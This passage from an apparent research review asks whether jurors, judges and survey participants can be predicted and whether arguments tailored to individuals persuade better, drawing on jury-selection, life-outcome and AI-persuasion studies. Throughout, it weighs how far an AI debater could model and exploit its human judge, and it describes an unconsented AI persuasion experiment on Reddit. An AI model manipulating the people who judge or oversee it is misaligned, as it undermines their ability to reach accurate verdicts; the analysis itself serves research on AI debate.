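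The models were small decision trees, which reach a prediction through a few yes-or-no questions about facts such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 percent of decisions. However, Manchanda and colleagues had first removed about 18 percent of the cases because no good model of the magistrate who decided them predicted them correctly. This raised the accuracy on the remaining cases and probably raised the 76 percent too. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so a model could often be right just by predicting refusal.

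Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of the removed cases and found an explanation for every one. Some records contained errors. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details at the hearing that were missing from the data. For example, two assault cases that looked alike in the database differed in how violent the assault was. Explanations are easy to find after reading the judge's own reasons, so some of these decisions may still have been partly random. But the cases show how missing information can make a judge look unpredictable. An AI debater would have less of this problem, because it would see everything that both sides had said to the judge.

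The closest thing to a retest of mock jurors is less encouraging for forecasters. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021), Hu, Whiting and Bernstein had online juries deliberate by text, then brought the same people together again under new pseudonyms to decide a similar case. The participants did not know they had worked together before. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the juries were consistent with their earlier decisions about 63 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues found that juries were about as consistent as individuals.

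If the juries chose between two equally common verdicts, 63 percent would correspond to a correlation of about 0.26. That is not far above the 16 percent that background and attitudes explained in the best case, and it is the best support for the ceiling argument among these results. But the second case was only similar to the first, so a jury could have changed its decision because the cases differed. To measure reliability, researchers would have to wait long enough for people to forget their first answers and then present the same case again.

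### The Fragile Families Challenge

The strongest evidence for a ceiling on predictability comes from research on how people's lives turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers competed to predict the same outcomes from the same data. The data covered 4,242 families who had a child in a large U.S. city around 2000. Each family was described by 12,942 variables, drawn from home visits, tests and interviews with parents, teachers and the children, collected until the children were 9.

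One hundred sixty teams tried to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could train their models on the outcomes of half the families, and Salganik and colleagues scored the forecasts on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The best forecasts explained about 20 percent of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent in each of the other four. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

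The teams used many different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the truth, and they tended to fail on the same families. A consultant's poor forecasts may be due to the limited data in a short questionnaire. These teams had thousands of variables and methods designed for prediction, so their results seem to be much stronger evidence of a limit on what can be predicted.

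Later work suggests that the six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median explained variance was 3 percent, and the best models typically improved on a single-variable regression by only 1 percentage point. Some outcomes were much more predictable. The best model explained 62 percent of the variance in the child's height, for example, but a simple model using the child's sex and height at age 9 did just as well.

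To find out why the forecasts failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. They divide forecast error into learning error, which arises when the model gets the average outcome wrong for people with a given set of answers, and irreducible error, which arises when people with identical answers have different outcomes.

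Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last survey. One girl's father died, and her grades fell. A boy was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games, so he did badly in the one term that counted. Other errors came from questions that were too crude or missing from the survey. A girl had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they had physical fights and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

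Irreducible error is therefore irreducible only for a particular set of questions, and better questions could lower it. The same reasoning, applied to verdicts, shows what can keep a forecast below the ceiling. When each term is a share of the variance in verdicts:

explained variance = reliability − stable differences that the questions miss − learning error

Low explained variance alone doesn't show which term is responsible. Researchers cannot measure the reliability of a child's grades at 15, because each child grows up only once, so the Challenge could not show how close the teams came to the ceiling. Researchers can measure the reliability of a judge's verdicts by having the judge decide the same debate twice.

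The Challenge also differs from AI debate in ways that should make verdicts easier to predict. The teams had to predict six years ahead, and deaths, moves and new schools could intervene, while a debater would have to predict only a few minutes or hours ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy in most predictions about people's lives, except possibly when the time horizon is very short, such as a day, or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide to the later one. Both exceptions could apply to a judge whose past verdicts the debater has seen.

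But learning error would remain a problem. Lundberg and colleagues point out that asking more questions lowers the irreducible error but can raise the learning error, because there are more possible combinations of answers and fewer people with each one. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived. A debater with a long description of its judge but few examples of the judge's verdicts could have the same problem.

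A survey's questions can matter more than its size. Cantrell and colleagues cite research in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a very large government registry did, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. This fits Giewat's advice to ask jurors specific questions. For a judge, those questions would be about the issue in dispute.

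### Simulating named individuals

Language models can now be used to try a more direct approach, reading about a particular person and answering questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared such simulations with people's own consistency. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 U.S. adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered survey questions, took a personality test and played economic games for real money, and did all three again two weeks later.

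In the revised version of the work, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant using different amounts of information, from basic demographics to the whole interview and their answers to other survey questions. This table compares the simulations that used both the interview and the survey with what a forecaster would score by treating everyone alike, and with how well the participants matched their own earlier answers.

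| What the model predicted | Same forecast for everyone | Simulation | Participants two weeks later | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (percent correct) | 59.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 67% |
| Personality scores (average error on a 5-point scale) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Choices in economic games (average error on a 0–1 scale) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 | None |

The survey answers come closest to the ceiling. Park and colleagues did slightly better with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which got 75.2 percent right and closed 79 percent of the gap. But the true ceiling might be higher than 79.5 percent, the rate at which participants agreed with themselves. A perfect simulation would give each person's most likely answer, while the person sometimes gives another. Similarly, in the example with a reliability of 0.5, jurors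 repeated their verdicts 75 percent of the time, but a perfect forecaster could be right 85 percent of the time.

Correlations allow a more exact comparison. On questions with answers in a natural order, such as from "agree" to "disagree", participants' first and second answers had a correlation of 0.76, so a perfect forecaster could explain 76 percent of the variance. The simulations had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants' answers, which means they explained about 41 percent, or a little over half of what was possible. On yes-or-no questions, they explained about 58 percent out of a possible 88, or two-thirds. (These correlations estimate agreement on the opinion behind each answer, which removes some of the effect of having only a few options to choose from.)

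An earlier analysis of the same participants produced a widely quoted accuracy of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the predictions were right 85 percent as often as people reproduced their own answers, not 85 percent of the time. This measure makes weak forecasts look good. In the newer results, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75 percent on it without using any information about individuals.

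This problem also affects tests of personality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many of the models tested stayed close to the population average when they predicted people's questionnaire answers from text. They could have a small average error without capturing what was different about anyone. GPT-4, an older model, showed the clearest signs of detecting differences between individuals, but only for some traits.

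The economic games show most clearly that people may be predictable even when a model predicts them poorly. Participants' later choices were closer to their first choices than the simulations were, so something about their behavior was stable. But simulations that used two hours of interview and a long survey were only about as accurate as those that used demographics alone, and none of them beat predicting the average choice. A separately trained model had a lower error of 0.24, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

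Park and colleagues traced the failure partly to the model, which predicted that people would act more like rational players maximizing their earnings than they did. They also suggested that people's descriptions of themselves may not reveal how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. A judge's verdict could be hard to predict for similar reasons, since people may describe their opinions accurately and still not know which arguments they find convincing. Park and colleagues did not test whether the simulations could predict how an individual would respond to an argument.

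The results on survey answers also help explain the consultants' record. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographics, such as age, race and political orientation, it got 60.4 percent of the answers right, closing 5 percent of the gap between treating everyone alike and the participants' own consistency. Training a model on other people's answers raised accuracy only to 62.2 percent when it was given just a person's demographics, compared with 75.2 percent when it was given interviews and surveys.

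When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each interview transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, the accuracy of simulations based on interviews alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A lawyer with 25 seconds per juror is closer to the position of the model given only demographics. That model's forecasts were almost useless, although the people in question were consistent enough to be predicted much better.

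## Whether better models and data beat the consultants

If jurors are as consistent as other people are when they judge the same thing twice, trial consultants are failing to predict some of what is predictable. They may lack the right information, or they may have it and use it badly. Researchers can check the second possibility by giving consultants and a statistical model the same facts about the same jurors. If the model predicts much better, the jurors were more predictable than the consultants' results suggested.

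### Three consultants and two statistical models

Murthy and colleagues made this comparison with 410 mock jurors recruited online. The jurors answered questions about their backgrounds, experiences and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful-termination lawsuit, and chose a verdict. Three professional consultants saw the questionnaires and the case materials but not the verdicts. For each juror, every consultant predicted a vote for the plaintiff or the defense, and the majority view was treated as the consultants' prediction.

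Murthy and colleagues trained two standard models on the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors and tested them on the other 137. The random forest builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their predictions. The nearest-neighbor model finds the training jurors whose answers were most like a new juror's and predicts the verdict most of them chose. The consultants predicted correctly for 69.3 percent of the test jurors, compared with 81.8 percent for the random forest and 79.6 percent for the nearest-neighbor model.

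These percentages mean little without knowing how the verdicts split, which one can work out from two other figures for each forecaster. Precision is the share of predicted plaintiff supporters who really supported the plaintiff, and recall is the share of actual plaintiff supporters whom the forecaster identified. The reported values fit a split of 78 jurors for the plaintiff and 59 for the defense, and they give these counts:

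| Forecaster | Plaintiff supporters identified (of 78) | Defense supporters identified (of 59) | Total right (of 137) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the plaintiff | 78 | 0 | 78 (57%) | 0% |
| Consultants | 59 | 36 | 95 (69%) | 14% |
| Nearest-neighbor model | 69 | 40 | 109 (80%) | 34% |
| Random forest | 67 | 45 | 112 (82%) | 39% |

The consultants got 17 more jurors right than they would have by always predicting the plaintiff, which requires no information about any individual. That margin is too large to put down to luck. The forest got 34 more right than the same baseline. Because the test was small, the size of the forest's advantage over the consultants is uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 6 to 20 percentage points.

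These consultants did well by the standards of earlier research. They explained 14 percent of the variance in verdicts, close to the top of the 5 to 16 percent range in the 1980 experiment with 367 jurors. But they were probably not near the limit, because the forest explained 39 percent using the same questionnaires. Even allowing for the small sample, the forest's true figure is probably above 25 percent.

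A lawyer choosing a jury would gain less from the forest than these figures suggest. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer can remove six jurors and picks them at random from those predicted to favor the defense. If the lawyer chose without any predictions, an average of 2.6 of the six would really favor the defense. The consultants' predictions would raise that average to 3.9, and the forest's would raise it to 4.8. So with the forest's much better predictions, the lawyer would remove less than one more opponent than with the consultants'.

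### Why the models did better

The forest used jurors' attitudes to predict 81.8 percent of them correctly, and adding demographic information such as race and gender didn't change that figure. Some of the most informative questions asked whether employment outcomes mostly reflect merit, whether losing a job is a big deal for someone willing to work hard, and whether people who are fired unfairly should move on instead of suing.

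The consultants saw these answers too. Murthy and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine many weak clues consistently, while a model applies the same rule to every juror. But two consultants made the same prediction for nearly nine jurors in ten, an agreement score of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They would have disagreed more if they had weighed the clues haphazardly, so they probably shared some mistaken ideas about which answers mattered.

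Training on 273 verdicts in the same case could also have corrected such mistakes in the models. The consultants had the same information as the models about each test juror, but they had to judge from experience with other cases how an attitude would translate into a verdict in this one. The two sides therefore did not work under identical informational constraints, although Murthy and colleagues say they did. The consultants might have done better after studying the same 273 examples, but the experiment cannot show how much better.

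This weakens the conclusion that consultants use information poorly, but it doesn't support the ceiling argument, because a lack of example verdicts is not a property of jurors. Large consulting firms already survey thousands of people and stage mock trials before a case, so they could also collect a few hundred verdicts on a summary of the case and train a model on them.

A powerful model can do very badly without such examples. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of criminal evidence were on a ten-point scale. They then gave three language models from 2025 each participant's demographic profile and asked them to predict that person's ratings. Predicting the average rating for everyone would typically have been off by 2.03 points. GPT-4.1 was typically off by 2.52 points, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and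 Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36.

Claude's ratings were on average 2.34 points too low, so much of its error was a constant bias that a modest number of real ratings could have corrected. Harrington and Stillwell improved accuracy substantially by training an open model on their participants' ratings, though they call this result preliminary. The forest is a much simpler kind of model than the three commercial models, but it had real ratings to learn from and information about jurors' attitudes, and they had neither.

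In ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors* (2023), Daniel Wolfe, a consultant at Magna Legal Services, says that AI can interpret much of the data, but that some insight and intuition come only from experience. If the consultants in the experiment had such insight, it rarely helped them. They were right about only 4 of the 25 jurors the forest got wrong, while the forest was right about 21 of the 42 the consultants got wrong. But the consultants never met the jurors, so they couldn't use any skill they had at reading people's manner or tone of voice.

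### The jurors every forecaster missed

The consultants and the forest were both wrong about 21 jurors, compared with about eight if their errors had been unrelated. The consultants and the nearest-neighbor model were both wrong about 18, so all three were wrong about at most 18 of the 137 jurors, or 13 percent. Murthy and colleagues write that all three did get some jurors wrong, and suggest that these people were inherently ambiguous.

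That would support a ceiling, but as in the Fragile Families Challenge, the forecasters may have failed on the same people because they all lacked the same information. They had only 29 pieces of information about each juror. A juror who trusts companies in general but whose sister lost her job after complaining about her boss might answer the questionnaire like a defense supporter and then vote for the plaintiff. All three forecasters could also wrongly predict the vote of a juror who misread the case summary, and no further question would have helped with that.

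Murthy and colleagues trained the forest on fewer questions, selected at random from about 17 attitude questions. On average, it classified 71.4 percent of the test jurors correctly with 8 questions, 76.8 percent with 12, and 80.2 percent with 15, compared with 81.8 percent with the full set. Even with 8 questions, it did slightly better than the consultants had done with the whole questionnaire.

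Each added question raised accuracy by roughly one percentage point, and the gains had only begun to shrink by the last question. Accuracy also kept rising as the models trained on more jurors. The forest's 82 percent could therefore probably be beaten in this case, although new questions might repeat what the old ones covered.

### How far the result extends

The forest learned how attitudes relate to verdicts in one lawsuit. Researchers have found that the traits that predict verdicts change from case to case, so a model trained on this case might be useless in a murder trial. In AI debate, a judge might decide questions about medicine one day and software the next. A debater would therefore need a model of the judge that carried over to new questions, which this experiment did not test.

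The jurors could also choose neither side, and Murthy and colleagues dropped those who did. This made the task easier, because undecided people are presumably the hardest to predict. It is unclear how many were dropped, because the training and test sets add up to all 410 jurors. Suppose undecided jurors had made up a fifth of the total, and a court had forced them into verdicts that nobody could predict better than a coin toss. The forest would then have predicted about 75 percent of all verdicts correctly and the consultants about 65 percent, which would have reduced the forest's lead from 12 points to about 10.

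Several of the questions came close to asking for the verdict. For example, someone who thinks people should not sue after an unfair firing has nearly said how they would vote in a lawsuit over one. In a real courtroom, the judge might not allow such a question, and jurors might answer less frankly in front of others than they would online. These differences probably make both the forest and the consultants look more accurate than they would be at a trial. They do not explain the gap between the two, since both had the answers to these questions.

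The jurors read a short summary and did not deliberate. That matters for predicting what a jury will do, but it matters less for AI debate, where a single judge often decides after reading a text.

The paper's first author, Ashwin Murthy, may also have a financial interest in the result. ABA Journal described him as the founder of Jurypicks, a startup developing software for jury selection, and used a wrongful-termination case to illustrate how the software would work. The paper declares no conflicts of interest. An independent team should repeat the experiment with several different cases, and ideally also give the consultants the training verdicts.

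### Experts and formulas in other fields

Researchers have been finding similar results for about a century, which makes this one harder to doubt. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces them to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would break the law again after release on parole. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had held a job, and gave each prisoner one point for every favorable factor. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

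Burgess compared this score with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists. Their predictions that a man would succeed on parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, and their predictions that he would fail were right 30 and 51 percent of the time. The score was right 86 percent of the time when it predicted success and 51 percent when it predicted failure, so it was only slightly better than the better psychiatrist on success and no better on failure. But it gave a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

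The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and other comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that when experts and statistical rules have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes, the rules almost never predict worse. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. According to Recht, the formulas were clearly more accurate than the experts in 46 percent of the 136 comparisons, about as accurate in 48 percent, and clearly less accurate in less than 6 percent. In the second meta-analysis, published in 2006, statistical methods did better in 52 percent of 48 comparisons and experts did better in 10 percent.

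Recht argues that this pattern follows almost from the definition of the contest. Suppose forecasters know only a juror's answers *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the share of people with those answers who side with the plaintiff. The best anyone can do is to predict the more common verdict among people with the same answers:

highest possible accuracy = average over jurors of max[*q*(*x*), 1 − *q*(*x*)]

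A table of the true rates would reach this accuracy, and an expert could beat it on average only by knowing something beyond the answers it uses. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg, so anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table.

In practice nobody has the true rates. With 29 pieces of information about each juror and 273 training jurors, probably no training juror matched a new one exactly, so the forest had to generalize from similar people. Recht warns that statistical prediction can fail when there are too few facts about each person, or too many, and that it loses accuracy as people change. So although a formula has an advantage in principle, we need evidence to know whether it beats real experts.

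Hiring and university admissions provide some of the clearest evidence. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled studies in which experts and formulas used the same kinds of information about applicants. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the outcome and the experts' had 0.28, so the formulas explained 19 percent of the variance and the experts 8 percent. The gap was smaller for promotions, at 0.42 against 0.36, and it almost disappeared for academic results other than grades. In many of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula.

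The experiment on jurors left open whether experts would still lose to a formula that had not learned from past outcomes, and these studies help answer that. In eight of the comparisons, the formula gave every score equal weight, so no outcomes were needed to set the weights. The formula predicted better in all eight, and the experts' correlations were about a third lower on average. If trial consultants are like these experts, giving them 273 verdicts might not have closed the gap.

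Kuncel and colleagues think experts pay too much attention to whatever stands out about a person and weigh the same facts differently from one applicant to the next. They cite research in which a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments predicted outcomes better than the expert did, because it applied the expert's views consistently. The jury consultants usually agreed with one another, so it seems more likely that they paid too much attention to the same striking answers than that they were inconsistent.

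Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of predictions about reoffending and found that 89 percent of the underlying studies had serious methodological limitations. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for experts' judgments. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) later published a better meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. They planned their analysis in advance and included only direct comparisons of risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment, which gave them 31 studies and 45,673 judgments. The tools still predicted violent, sexual and other offenses better, including after adjustments for the risk of bias.

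### Better forecasts and premise 3

According to premise 3, the consultants' results were modest because individuals are hard for anyone to predict. But much of the shortfall in the wrongful-termination case had another cause, since a standard model predicted the same people far better from the same answers. Given the wider research, this was probably not a fluke, although a gap of 12 percentage points is on the large side.

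But the lack of a statistical formula cannot explain all of the weak results with jurors. In the experiment with 367 jurors, a regression already combined the answers, and it explained only 5 to 16 percent of the variance in verdicts. If the verdicts were more predictable than that, the researchers must have asked the wrong questions or used too simple a model. Murthy and colleagues asked about attitudes close to the dispute and got much better forecasts, which suggests that the questions were a large part of the problem. Dropping the undecided jurors probably improved their forecasts too.

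The jurors' consistency, or reliability, limits how much of the variance a forecast can explain, so the forest's 39 percent implies a reliability of roughly 0.4 or more in this case. The true minimum may be somewhat lower, because the jurors filled in the questionnaire just before reading the case, and a passing mood could have affected both their answers and their verdicts. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 16 percent.

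None of this shows that anyone could have changed the verdicts. Every juror read the same summary with the same arguments, so the forest could learn only how different people respond to one fixed case. Suppose it gives two jurors the same 40 percent chance of siding with the plaintiff. One might switch sides after hearing more about the employer's motives, while the other might not respond to any argument. The forest couldn't distinguish them, because its training data didn't include any juror's response to a different argument. To learn which arguments persuade which jurors, researchers would have to vary the arguments and record how different kinds of people respond to each version.

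## How much an argument gains from being tailored to one person

Even if judges are predictable, they may all find the same argument most convincing, in which case a debater would gain nothing from tailoring its arguments to each one.

This possibility supports a stronger version of the ceiling argument. That version drops premise 3, that individuals are hard to predict, and requires only that people respond to arguments in much the same way. Researchers have tested whether they do by having AI systems try to persuade people with and without information about each person.

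### Two ways judges can differ

The tailoring gain is how much a debater's chance of winning improves when it chooses an argument for each judge instead of giving all judges the best single argument. Suppose half the judges are skeptics, with a 30 percent chance of voting for the debater before they hear any argument, and half are sympathizers, with a 60 percent chance. The debater can cite statistics, quote an expert or describe an example. The table gives the debater's chance of winning with each argument in two imaginary cases.

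| How judges respond | Judges | Statistics | Expert | Example | Best argument for each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Skeptics | 40% | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Alike | Sympathizers | 70% | 66% | 62% | 70% |
| Alike | All judges | 55% | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Differently | Skeptics | 40% | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Differently | Sympathizers | 62% | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| Differently | All judges | 51% | 52% | 51% | 55% |

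When judges respond alike, statistics add 10 percentage points for both sympathizers and skeptics. The debater wins 55 percent of the time by citing statistics to everyone, and tailoring adds nothing. Knowing that the two types start 30 points apart doesn't help the debater choose an argument. Tailoring would also add nothing if every argument moved sympathizers twice as far as skeptics, because statistics would still be best for both.

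When judges respond differently, skeptics prefer statistics and sympathizers prefer the example. The best single argument is the expert, which is neither type's favorite but wins 52 percent of the time. A lawyer giving one speech to a mixed jury would have to make a similar compromise. A debater that gave each judge the argument that judge prefers would win 55 percent of the time, a tailoring gain of 3 points.

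To get all 3 points, the debater has to identify every judge's type correctly. If it gives each judge the favorite argument of the type it guesses, its win rate in percent is 47 + 8*q*, where *q* is the share of judges it guesses correctly. It has to be right about more than 62.5 percent of them to beat the expert argument. At the 69 percent accuracy of the consultants in the wrongful-termination experiment, it would gain only 0.5 points, and at the random forest's 82 percent it would gain 1.6. So an experiment can find a small gain either because people respond alike or because the persuader knew too little about them.

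### The case that people respond alike

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) gives the fullest defense of the stronger premise. Drawing on a series of randomized experiments, Coppock argues that partisans on both sides change their minds when they receive new information. This contradicts the common belief that arguing with political opponents is useless and that unwelcome information may even harden their views. As Coppock states it, the main claim is that everyone moves in the same direction by about the same amount, which would leave very little to gain from tailoring. People who disagreed before would still disagree about as much afterwards, but both would have moved toward the persuader's position.

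If this were exactly true of every argument, judges would always be like those in the first half of the table. But researchers usually see how each person responds to only one message, so they have to compare group averages. Suppose a message moves half of the people in each party by 8 points and the other half not at all. Both parties would move by 4 points on average and appear to respond alike, despite the differences within each party. A debater that could tell the two halves apart might do better with a different message for the half that didn't move.

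When two arguments are almost equally good on average, small differences between judges can also change which one works better on a particular judge. Choosing correctly would then help a debater only slightly with any one judge, but the debater could repeat that gain in many debates.

The federal judges in the sentencing study by Clancy and colleagues weighed the same facts differently, which gives some reason to doubt that judges respond alike. A debater might exploit this by emphasizing the facts a particular judge weighs most heavily. But the study varied the offenders and their crimes, and did not test different ways of arguing about the same offender.

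### The largest experiment on tailoring

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest test. In three experiments, adults in the UK discussed a political issue for nine minutes on average with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people.

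The researchers decided at random which conversations to tailor, and they tried three methods:

- They told the model the person's starting score and the person's own written explanation of it.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the same information and nine further facts about the person, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
- They gave all of this information to a second model, which picked the most promising of several possible replies.

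Without tailoring, conversations moved people an average of 8.5 points toward the model's position. Tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The gain is very probably real, but tailoring increased the effect by only about 5 percent.

This average combines 11 estimates for different experiments, groups of models and kinds of training. They range from −0.20 to 0.94 points, though some are so imprecise that the true value could be close to 2. The estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same everywhere. The weighted average is 0.48 points for models that their developers had already trained for general use and 0.35 points for models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, a difference that chance could easily explain.

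Tailoring this weak would matter mainly in close debates, because a small shift in opinion changes a verdict only when the judge is almost undecided. Suppose judges' opinions after a debate were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each judge voted for the closer side. A shift of 0.43 points would change about one verdict in 230. If the opinions were instead spread evenly within 10 points of the middle, the same shift would change about one verdict in 47.

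Finding a better argument for everyone helped much more than tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, increased the effect by 2.29 points, more than five times the gain from tailoring. Two strategies that adapt to the listener did worse than just telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's core moral values lowered the effect by 0.78 points, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing lowered it by 1.53 points. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies may work better for human persuaders, for example if people see AI as less empathetic.

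They conclude that their results support theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages. This is a reasonable reading, but the 0.43 points measure only what the models gained from information they had in advance. A model without that information still read everything the person wrote during the conversation and could tailor its replies by answering their objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved them about 3 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. That advantage may have come partly from responding to the individual and partly from the additional facts a longer exchange allows. In AI debate, the judge often just reads what both sides have written, so a debater can't learn about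 the judge during the debate. Information about the judge from earlier debates could therefore help a debater more than prior information about people helped these models.

### Why smaller experiments seem to disagree

A widely cited experiment appears to show that tailoring is powerful. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants in the United States debate issues such as school uniforms with another person or with GPT-4. Each participant argued an assigned side for about 10 minutes and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

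When GPT-4 had these six facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than when two people debated without them. That difference combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human debater with GPT-4. To isolate tailoring, we can compare GPT-4 with and without the facts, and the odds were 48.7 percent higher with them. If someone had an even chance of ending up above a certain level of agreement without tailoring, tailoring would raise that chance to about 60 percent.

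Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a *P* value of 0.04, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance only 4 percent of the time if tailoring had no effect. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they raised the value to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and advised caution in attributing the result to tailoring. The confidence interval runs from a 2.9 percent decrease in the odds to a 127.6 percent increase. In the example above, tailoring could therefore have changed the chance from 50 percent to anything between 49 and 69 percent. The range is so wide because only 150 people took part in each of the two kinds of debate with GPT-4.

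Human debaters who received the six facts did no better than those who did not. They had only a few minutes to read the facts and work out how to use them, so this result may be weak evidence about what a consultant could do with more time.

Other experiments found no clear advantage for tailored messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 use information about individuals to write political messages for them. The messages were persuasive, but on average no more so than untailored ones.

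*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic message, a tailored message and two kinds of conversation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that almost 3,700 U.S. adults took part and that their opinions on immigration or school curricula moved by about 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did no better than the generic one. The researchers checked the texts and found the same underlying claims in every group, with only the presentation changing. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to reword an argument for each person, but not whether it helps to choose a different argument for each person, which is what the debater in the table does.

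*Can AI Change Your View?* reports an experiment outside the laboratory. University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in a Reddit community where people state an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. The researchers did not tell the community during the experiment, so the people they tried to persuade had not consented. For tailored replies, a language model read up to 100 of a person's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

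Tailored replies changed the person's mind 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for generic replies. The analysis covered only 478 posts in three conditions, because the researchers dropped more than half of the original posts after users deleted them. If the posts were split evenly among the conditions, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 percentage points either way. The generic replies also responded to the person's own post, which usually explains why they hold the opinion, so the five guessed traits may have added little.

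In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations as well as opinions. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participates read six short appeals for cancer charities and could donate some or all of a 10-cent bonus. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the appeals, which were at most 280 characters long. Some were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different kind of reader. The first experiment found no gain from tailoring but a penalty for appeals written for the wrong reader, while the second found a gain but no penalty.

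Testing appeals on readers they weren't written for is a useful check, because a writer with a particular audience in mind may write an appeal that works better on everyone, which would not be a tailoring gain. But this comparison can exaggerate what tailoring achieves. In the second half of the table, giving both types their favorite argument wins 8 points more than giving each type the other's favorite, but only 3 points more than using the expert for everyone.

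*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), reports that the more liberal participants were, the more willing they were to donate to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones. A difference of one standard deviation in liberalism corresponded to a difference of about $2 out of $100. A single message that appealed to both liberals and conservatives might have achieved some of this gain.

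Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads were slightly but consistently more persuasive when they matched people's personalities. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people a pop-up warning that an ad might be targeting them, but the advantage remained. If this also holds for AI debate, designers cannot rely on warning judges that a debater may have studied them.

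These results disagree less than they seem to, because small experiments cannot measure a gain of half a point. Judging by the precision of Hackenburg and colleagues' largest comparison, an experiment would need more than 40,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. The results with GPT-4 and on Reddit are compatible with a gain of that size, with no gain, and with a much larger one. When a small experiment does find a significant gain, it has probably overestimated it, because only large estimates reach significance in a small sample.

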